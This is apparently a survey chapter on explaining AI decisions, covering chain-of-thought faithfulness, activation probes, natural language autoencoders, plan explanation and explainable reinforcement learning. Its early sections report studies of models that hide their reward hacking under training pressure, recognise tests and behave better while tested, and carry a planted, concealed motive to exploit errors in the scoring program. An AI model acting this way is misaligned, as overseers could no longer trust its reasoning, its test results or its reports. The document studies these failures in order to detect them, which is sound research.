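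If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. This evidence comes from one small run, but it is a reason to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

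A lender could create the same problem by penalising a language model for every explanation that mentioned an applicant's postcode. The model would probably stop mentioning postcodes, but the decisions might still depend on them.

### Testing accounts of a model's internal workings

Researchers who don't trust the text can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe, a classifier trained on activations, to predict whether a model would use a cue. Even before the model had written any reasoning, the probe did as well as a language model that read the complete chain of thought.

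A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the cue, but the model may not use that information. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, therefore relies on interventions. Researchers change the supposed mechanism and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. An intervention can change behaviour simply by damaging the model, so researchers should compare its effect with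 that of a random change of the same size.

Another approach is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. This resembles testing attributions with planted answers, but the investigator has to discover a motive instead of recovering known weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scores its answers. Its training data included invented documents about 52 of these errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

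A second language model then investigated the first, using different tools in different runs. It succeeded if its report established that the first model knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into parts, each meant to represent a single concept. Another was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary text.

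| What the investigator could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Made it possible to find the motive | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | More successes | No reliable improvement |
| Only the data from the first stage, including the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

The last row shows why a test of an interpretability tool needs a simple baseline. An investigator that searched the first-stage data for "reward model", the technical term for the scoring program, often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them. An earlier audit of the same model by Bricken and colleagues (2025) succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its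 training data included the invented documents.

A network processes text in a series of layers, and the NLA's success also depended on which layer the researchers trained it on. It revealed the motive when trained on a layer just before the middle, which they chose because earlier work had found the relevant activity there. That choice would be harder in a real audit. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring program. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found. The test covered one planted motive in one model, and the company that developed the tool ran the test.

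### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

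Lindsey also argues that it is urgent to find out whether tools that read activations are accurate, because developers depend on them more as models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Nobody can compare the description with a correct one, because nobody knows what the activations mean, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains. Training therefore rewards accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as

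share explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't prove the description is true. The two copies might have developed a private code in which, say, the order of the sentences carries information a human reader would miss. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

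The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and so were statements that recurred at several points in the text. But the researchers could establish this only for statements about what the model had read, which can be compared with the text. They had no such check for statements about what the model was inferring or intending, which matter most to an auditor.

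Editing the description provides some evidence about those statements. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

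In another experiment, the instructions asked for an odd number while a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers increased more than after a random change to the activations. This is better evidence than the mouse example that the description had captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't tell the model to prefer odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

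Researchers can also change the situation and check whether the descriptions change as expected. Signs that a model recognises a test should appear in an NLA's descriptions more often during tests than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests, including 7 in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

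These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model suspected anything. In one set of tests, the NLA detected recognition less often than the model wrote about it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response. Describing every point would take a lot of computation, since each description is about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. If an NLA's description doesn't mention something, that is therefore no more conclusive than if a chain of thought doesn't mention it.

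Other tools need the same checks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved method for listing the concepts represented in a model's middle layers, and judge it by how reliably it reveals the intermediate results that the model uses. With the loan formula, the lender could ask a language model to score someone who earns €4,000, owes €1,000 and has paid late once. If the model subtracts the debt first, 35 should appear inside it before it writes the answer, 27. But 35 might be missing because the model did the sum in another order. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a related technique to follow how ideas develop inside a model as it writes each token of its reasoning, and train a classifier on the results to detect unfaithful reasoning. Such a classifier also learns any mistakes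 in its training labels, so its users should ask how the researchers decided which reasoning was unfaithful.

The most convincing confirmation is evidence that doesn't depend on the tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had concluded from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

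## What an explanation of a sequence of decisions must answer

The loan model decides on one application at a time, and its decision doesn't change the next applicant's income or debt. A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes its location, its remaining charge and what its sensors detect next. The reason for an action may therefore be its effect several steps later.

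### Agents, policies and expected return

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, called a state, and chooses an action. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes between plans and policies. A plan is a list of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A policy gives an action for every state, including unexpected ones.

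Planning software usually works out a plan from a model, written by a person, that lists what each action requires and changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, or return. The hospital robot's rewards are all negative because it loses points for time, battery use and collisions.

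Nobody can know in advance exactly what will happen after an action, so training relies on averages. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the expected return of action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the next reward, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows its policy from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 points three steps later counts as 7.29 now. The hospital robot's trips are short, so its designers set γ to 1.

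Suppose the robot can reach a ward by a short route through the entrance hall or a long one along a service corridor. The short route takes two minutes and the long one four, and the robot loses one point per minute. Battery use deducts one more point on either route. A collision deducts 50 points. The chance of a collision is 1 in 10 in the hall and 1 in 50 in the corridor, which lowers the expected return by 5 points and 1 point respectively. The short route therefore has an expected return of −8 and the long one −6, so the robot takes the corridor. An explanation of this choice has to include the risk of a collision, even though a collision was unlikely on either route.

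### How a sequence differs from a single decision

Some actions make sense only because of a later one. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. This lets the network meet the evening's peak demand without exceeding its thermal limits. By then the load is too high to reconfigure the network. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon's demand could easily take the reversal for a mistake.

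An action also determines what the agent finds out. If the robot takes the corridor, its sensors don't record how crowded the hall was, so the log of that trip can't show whether the detour was necessary. A lender, by contrast, has all of an applicant's data before the decision and can rerun the model on it at any time.

Finally, a different action would also have changed what came after it. To find out how a higher income would have affected the loan decision, the lender changes one number and runs the model once. But if the robot had entered the hall, every later state would have been different, and the robot would have chosen new actions in those states. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore take the trajectory, the full record of states, actions and observations in one run, as the thing to explain.

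### Six questions about a plan

Fox and colleagues list six questions that people may ask about a plan. They think a request for an explanation is really an attempt to get a piece of knowledge that the questioner believes the system has. The hospital examples here are invented:

| Question | Example for the robot | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why did it charge at noon? | The later action that charging makes possible |
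| Why didn't you do something else? | Why didn't it go through the hall? | A plan with the alternative, which fails or is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | Why is the corridor safer? | Both plans, scored on the measure the person named |
| Why can't you do that? | Why can't it deliver to Ward 5? | An unmet requirement, or a proof that no plan works |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Why did it stop and change its route? | The fact that changed, and the later action that relied on it |
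| Why do I not need to replan? | Why does it carry on although it is late? | Evidence that the rest of the plan still works |

"Because it got me closer to the goal" doesn't answer the first question, since it is true of almost any sensible action. According to the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, a well-known method traces the links from the action to the later actions that depend on it, and from those to the goal. For example, charging at noon gives the robot enough power to reach the hospital's annexe at two, where a patient needs medicine. Fox and colleagues suspect that when a plan is short enough for the person to see such links unaided, someone who asks "Why did you do that?" has a foil in mind, an action they would have chosen instead, and wants to know why the planner didn't choose it.

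The answer to that question depends on how the two plans are scored, because one may take longer but cost less. If the planner minimised time and the person asks about cost, Fox and colleagues accept the reply that the planner used a different measure, provided its plan is faster. This reply correctly explains the choice, but the person may still object that the planner should have minimised cost.

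"Why can't you do that?" is easy to answer when one of the action's requirements is unmet, for example because a lift is locked. It is much harder to answer when no plan reaches the goal. A computer can sometimes prove that no plan exists by checking every reachable state, but Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn such a search into a short argument. Chakraborti and colleagues' survey describes two other ways to explain the failure. One is to find a change to the starting facts that would make the goal reachable, such as "The robot could reach Ward 5 if the fire door were open." The other is to simplify the planning problem until a person can see which intermediate step is impossible.

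Questions about replanning arise while the agent carries out its plan. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission, whose software kept a list of the facts that the plan's actions relied on. At time 215 the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected, but the plan required it to travel from one to the other at time 401. The software could therefore justify a new plan long before that trip was due, by identifying the changed fact and the later action that had become impossible.

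A person may also wonder why an agent *doesn't* replan. If they have noticed a real but harmless deviation, such as a current that slows the vehicle when its schedule has time to spare, the software has to show that the remaining actions still fit the schedule. If everything is going as planned but the person expected something else, the software has to show why the plan predicted what they are seeing.

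### Inserting the action a person would have chosen

To answer "Why didn't you do something else?", Fox and colleagues propose building the alternative future and comparing it with the planned one:

1. Follow the original plan up to the point where the person would have acted differently.
2. Insert the person's action.
3. Let the planner work out the rest of the plan from the resulting state.
4. Compare the total costs of the two plans from that point on.

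In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) tried explaining plans for a simulated warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. In the best plan, Tom visits shelf 6 and leaves without the pallet, and Jerry later moves both pallets. A user might reasonably ask why Tom doesn't pick up the pallet when he is there.

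| Requirement added to the plan | What happens to the pallet at shelf 6 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jerry delivers it | 20.003 |
| Tom picks it up during that visit | Tom puts it straight back down, and Jerry delivers it later | 23.504 |
| Tom delivers it to shelf 1 | Tom goes to shelf 1 first, then comes back for it | 21.505 |

The plan that takes 23.504 follows the user's suggestion only literally. The user wanted to see what would happen if picking up the pallet served a purpose, but the planner undid the action at once. Similarly, when Fox and colleagues required an idle planetary rover to take part in a plan, the planner sent it on a trip that achieved nothing. Cashmore and colleagues know of no general way to guarantee that an inserted action plays an essential part. They suggest forbidding the planner's workarounds or letting the user refine the question, as in the table's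 last row.

The comparison also shows that the plan takes 1.502 time units longer if Tom delivers the pallet, but not why. The delay comes from the warehouse's rules. A robot can unload only onto a shelf that a robot has already scanned, and it can't scan while carrying a pallet, so a robot without a pallet has to visit shelf 1 before the delivery. A user can predict what will happen with other pallets from these rules, but not from the two durations alone. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their display doesn't show causes, and suggest adding a diagram of how the actions in each plan depend on one another.

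The procedure can also show that the person's alternative is better than the planner's choice, since planners don't always find the best plan. In that case, the answer to "Why didn't you do something else?" is that the planner didn't find the better plan.

### Correcting a difference between two pictures of the world

Replanning helps a person who has the same facts as the planner but can't work through all the alternatives. Often, though, the person has different facts. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, object that earlier methods justified a plan entirely in terms of the planner's own model, which they compare to a soliloquy. In model reconciliation, the explanation corrects the person's model of the situation instead:

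person's model + correction = a model in which the plan is the best one

The method looks for the smallest correction that achieves this. Suppose a nurse expects the hospital robot to use the hall. The nurse doesn't know that a school group is visiting, so they think the hall is as safe as the corridor, with an expected loss of 1 point when it is actually 5. They also don't know about a new ramp in the corridor, so they think that route uses 2 points of battery when it actually uses 1.

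| What the nurse has been told | Long route | Short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7 | −4 | Short |
| The ramp | −6 | −4 | Short |
| The school group | −7 | −8 | Long |
| Both | −6 | −8 | Long |

"A school group is in the hall" is therefore enough. The nurse is still wrong about the ramp, but that mistake doesn't affect the choice of route. If they later ask about a trip on which the ramp matters, they will need another correction.

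Several corrections may be equally small, and according to the 2020 survey, users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The original method also assumed that the planner knew what the person believed, an assumption later researchers have tried to relax. For example, a hospital robot that doesn't know what a nurse believes could ask which route the nurse had expected and why.

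A more serious problem is that the explanation corrects only the person's model, not the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the planning approach, defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that model too. A false claim that the hall was closed would meet this definition. The original method avoids invented facts by taking its corrections from the robot's own model, but that model may be out of date. If the school has cancelled its visit, the nurse was right about the hall and the explanation will mislead them. The nurse therefore also needs a way to correct the robot.

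People can also disagree with a plan without holding a mistaken belief. A nurse who objects to the corridor because patients sleep beside it may have all the robot's facts but care about something its designers left out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a person's question as an extra constraint on the plan. Adding "keep out of the corridor at night" and replanning would show the nurse how much worse the robot would do on its other goals.

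### Agents with written goals and rules

Engineers sometimes write an agent's goals and rules explicitly so that software can extract reasons from them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studies agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card and uses it to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six items, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out, and a preference for the kitchen over a shop. If the question is "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer contains only two of the six, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using it, because the other four explain choices the questioner has not disputed.

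The state that led to an action may be gone by the time somebody asks about it. A crowd in a hospital hall disperses, for example, whereas a lender keeps a loan application on file. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) therefore describes a method that stores snapshots of earlier states. The method is for behaviour trees, the branching structures of checks and actions that control many robots. In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer, and a caregiver reviewing the session asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The explanation is that the robot had rated the user's frustration at 0.8 and would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

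### Splitting a learned policy's reward

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no written goals or rules to consult. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. An incident report about a robot would usually concern such a sequence. Saulières suspects that researchers have rarely explained sequences because they followed the example of classifiers, where an explanation usually covers one output or the whole model.

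Reward decomposition explains a single action by splitting its expected return into parts that people understand. For the hospital robot, the designers keep time, battery and collisions separate during training, so that

Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_battery(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

Subtracting one route's parts from the other's gives what researchers call a reward difference explanation:

| | Time | Battery | Collision | Total |
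|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −4 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| Short route | −2 | −1 | −5 | −8 |
| Long minus short | −2 | 0 | +4 | +2 |

The robot takes the long route because the lower collision risk (+4) outweighs the lost time (−2). With a dozen kinds of reward, a full table would be hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only the lower collision risk.

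The totals depend on the designers' judgment of how many points to deduct for a collision. If they had chosen 25 instead of 50, both routes would score −5.5, and with any smaller deduction the robot would use the hall. A hospital that wants to know whether the robot is too cautious therefore has to examine the weights as well as the differences, just as a refused borrower may ask why one late payment takes 8 points off their score.

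The estimates may also be wrong. If the true chance of a collision in the hall is 1 in 25, the short route should score −5, which makes it the better choice. The decomposition would still correctly describe the mistaken estimates behind the robot's decision. The error could last, because a robot that avoids the hall collects no new evidence about it.

### Causal models of action and effect

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph of variables to show how an action leads to its reward, which a table of rewards doesn't show. Each arrow in the graph means that a particular action lets one variable affect another. A person draws the arrows, and the software learns the size of each effect from the agent's training records. To answer a "why" question, the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward and gives only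 the beginning and end of that chain. For the hospital robot, the full chain might run from charging to a full battery, then to a trip to the annexe, and finally to delivered medicine.

To answer a "why not" question, the software simulates the conditions under which the other action would have been the best choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. Madumal and colleagues used an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. To explain why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks, the software reported that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The agent had one depot, and in the simulated conditions it would have had three.

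In their study, 120 people watched clips of the game, most people with explanations, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The group given causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, compared with 9.0 for a group told which variables an action was likely to increase and 8.5 for a group given no explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8, so the group without explanations had learned little from the clips. The causal explanations improved people's predictions but made no significant difference to their trust in the agent.

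The graph describes how actions affect the game, but the agent's neural network may not use the same chain of causes. The causal model predicted up to 95% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II, which suggests that it captures something about the agent, but it predicted only 57% for a simulated walking robot whose movements vary continuously. Another weakness is that people draw the arrows by hand, and any arrow they leave out removes a possible reason from every explanation. Saulières describes later work that learns the graph from the agent's experience.

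### Summaries of telling moments

A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the robot wants to know how it behaves in general. Nobody can watch thousands of hours of recordings, so some methods select a few moments that reveal the most about the policy. HIGHLIGHTS, which Saulières describes, selects states by their importance and shows what happened just before and after them. A common measure of importance is

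importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

where the highest and lowest values are taken over the available actions. At the junction between the two routes, the importance is −6 − (−8) = 2. In an empty corridor, keeping left or right might change the expected return by only 0.1. At the top of a staircase, a wrong turn could cost the robot 60 points, so the summary would show the staircase first. If the robot passes twenty staircases a day, however, the summary could consist of nothing else. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore looks for moments that differ from one another.

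The importance of a state comes from the agent's own estimates, so the summary can miss dangers the agent never learned to recognize. If training never taught the robot that wet floors are dangerous, it will assign similar expected returns to all its actions on a wet floor, and the summary will leave those moments out. A buyer should therefore also ask for recordings of situations that the hospital's staff consider risky.

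Summaries become more complicated when several robots act independently and each sees only its own surroundings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) combine the robots' logs into a diagram that shows which tasks had to come before others and which robots worked together. Their software uses the diagram to answer questions about when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what they do next. The order of two tasks is often unclear from the logs, so the answers distinguish what must happen from what may. For example, task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, while task B "may" need to be.

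### Questions for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when it can use tools, such as web searches or a booking system, and choose its next step after reading the result. Chaduvula and colleagues list questions that people ask about such agents, including why the agent chose a tool, why it abandoned a strategy and why it failed to recover from an error. Most of these resemble questions about plans. Suppose the hospital uses a language-model agent to schedule deliveries:

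| Question | Related question about a plan | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it search the old ward list now? | Why did you do that, and not something else? | The tools available at that step and what the agent had read so far |
| Why did it stop trying to book the lift? | Why do I need to replan now? | The result that made the earlier strategy look hopeless |
| Why did it carry on after an error message? | Why do I not need to replan? | Evidence that the rest of the task didn't depend on the failed step |
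| Where did the wrong room number come from? | No direct equivalent | The step at which the number first appeared |

Chaduvula and colleagues call the agent's written reasoning necessary but insufficient, since it can be unfaithful. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's reply and the change in the agent's records, and pointing out any mismatch. If the agent writes "I will check that the ward is open" and the log contains no such check, a reader can notice this without knowing how the model works internally, but can't tell from the log why the agent skipped the check.

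An attribution for a single step can help explain why an agent chose a tool, but Chaduvula and colleagues want it accompanied by the alternatives the agent had and the information it was acting on. Knowing that the word "ward" strongly influenced the search doesn't help somebody much if they don't know that a newer list was available.

Finding where an error entered is harder because the visible failure may come much later. Chaduvula and colleagues describe slow failures, in which the agent's picture of the situation drifts from the facts, and fast ones, in which a single wrong choice ruins the run. If the scheduling agent copies room 214 as 241, it may then sensibly plan the route, book the lift and notify the nurse, all for the wrong room. An explanation of the final step alone would not reveal the copying error.

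*PIVOT* (2026) proposes working backwards from the wrong result to the earliest decision where another choice would plausibly have led to success. An investigator can test a candidate decision by restarting the agent from that point with a different choice, much as Fox and colleagues test a person's preferred action. The investigator should run the agent several times with the original choice and several times with the alternative, as in the cue test.

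The earliest decision that could have prevented a failure isn't necessarily a mistake. The scheduling agent might have avoided the wrong room by phoning the nurse at the start, but looking the room up was reasonable. Its mistake was copying the number incorrectly. Someone who wants to prevent such failures may want to know about the phone call, while someone who has to decide what went wrong needs to know about the copying error. The specification should therefore state whether the explanation must identify the earliest decision that could have prevented the failure or the mistake that caused it.

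## Testing explanations of sequences of decisions

Suppose the hospital robot's software explains every turn the robot makes, and a tester finds that 95% of the explanations are true. That would be a good result for loan letters, but a delivery may involve 20 turns. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 explanations are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In practice the errors may be related. If the software misreads the battery level at the start of a delivery, every later explanation that mentions the battery will be wrong. Depending on how the errors cluster, if 95% of turns are explained correctly, the share of deliveries explained correctly throughout could be anywhere from zero to 95%. The tester should therefore count correctly explained deliveries as well as correctly explained turns.

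Researchers also often have no correct action to compare a decision with. A lender can check an old approval against whether the borrower repaid, but the robot's log doesn't record whether each turn was correct. Two routes may be equally good, and a late delivery doesn't show which turn caused the delay. Many researchers instead ask people to predict the agent's next action, as Madumal and colleagues did with StarCraft II. But people can predict a move without knowing its purpose. A nurse who sees the robot turn left at the pharmacy every day can predict the next left turn without knowing whether the robot is going to charge or to deliver medicine.

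### Questions about the next move and about the goal

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe tests that cover different stretches of an agent's behaviour. With the hospital robot, participants might get these questions:

| What the test measures | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it turn left or right? | People may guess correctly, and one turn reveals little about a long trip |
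| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the charger or the ward? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and may have to label each one by hand |
| Overall goal | Does it mainly try to save time or avoid collisions? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each possible goal |
| Counterfactual | What change would make it use the hall? | A counterfactual explanation would give away the answer |

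For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how much the team gets done and how often its members get in each other's way. A hospital could count completed deliveries and the times the robot and a nurse block each other in a doorway. Both figures may improve because the nurses get used to the robot, so the hospital also needs a comparison group of nurses who work with it without explanations.

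### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. The researchers included this goal because people who debug an agent also have to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to them.

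They recruited 100 people online. Each person answered four questions with each of four explanation methods, choosing the agent's goal from the list of four:

| What participants saw | Correct goal | Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
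| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would score 25%. Only the video helped with all four goals. The reward summary helped mostly with the agent whose goal was to die, which participants could identify from the minus signs because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, about 30% of their answers were correct. Participants who saw the sentence about the next action scored 46.5% on the agent that tried to survive, but this may partly reflect how often they chose "survive", which made up 144 of their 400 answers across all four goals. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

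Participants said they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although they were right about half as often with the sentence, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between self-rated understanding and accuracy. Participants' confidence in individual answers helped indicate whether they were right with the video, but it was misleading with the sentence, where people who felt very confident were right only 21% of the time.

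The video showed the agent playing, so participants may have recognised the goal as they would from any recording. No group watched ordinary recordings for comparison, so the survey doesn't show that the video worked as an explanation. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that scored best. The result for the other three methods is more troubling, because participants using them scored close to chance even though there were only four possible answers.

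A hospital could run the same test in a simulator by training one robot to save time, another to avoid collisions and a third to save battery. It should also train one with a goal no hospital would choose, such as avoiding the busiest wards, because staff need explanations most when something has gone wrong.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

People may understand an agent's general approach well enough to describe it but not to predict what it will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied 124 people who had not taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars that split the expected reward into parts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before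 seeing any explanation for it, and at the end they described how the agent made its decisions.

Only the group that saw both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The bars and the maps also helped people notice different things. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, a mistake left over from random moves during training. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps.

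The explanations had no such consistent effect on predictions. On four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted the attack correctly, so explanations could add little. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Participants with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One said it was confusing to work out the main factor from all the maps and bars.

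Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over such different situations cancels out the effects. A hospital should therefore report the results for a crowded hall, a low battery and a locked lift separately. It should also decide beforehand whether it wants staff to describe the robot's priorities or predict its next move, since an explanation that helps with one may hinder the other.

### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

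Researchers often infer what an agent has learned by looking at a saliency map and watching the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims of this kind in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

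Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict:

feature X is highlighted → the agent has learned R → the agent does B

They then changed the state of the game, for example by moving a wall, and checked whether the map changed as the claim predicted. Because the game draws each new image, this method avoids the blurred or blanked-out images that many saliency methods create, which could never occur in play.

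In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known explanation is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers moved or mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not consistently follow the tunnel. This is evidence against the agent recognising tunnels wherever they are. The experiment measured the highlighting, not where the ball went, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

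The other experiments used Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often highlighted, which suggested that the agent was using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so its play depended on the displayed score. Yet the highlighting stayed almost the same, so a viewer could not have told from it which change reduced the reward most. Another test examined the impression that enemies were highlighted more strongly when they came close. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support it, and moving the enemies barely changed the highlighting.

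Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for establishing them. They tested one type of agent in two games, so other agents may have maps that follow their behaviour more closely. Their procedure is easy to apply to other agents. For example, if a map highlights people whenever the hospital robot slows down, a tester can add or remove people in the simulator and measure the robot's speed.

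### Benchmarks and the share of studies with people

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare explanation methods on the same tasks and measures. It provides six game environments with trained agents and recorded play. Four of its five measures test faithfulness by changing inputs and observing what the agent chooses, and the fifth tests stability.

These measures have the same weaknesses as the replacement tests for loan decisions, and they cover only single actions. Xiong and colleagues chose not to test explanations on people, partly because the results would depend on participants' skill. A method could therefore score highest on this benchmark without helping anyone understand what an agent's actions were leading to.

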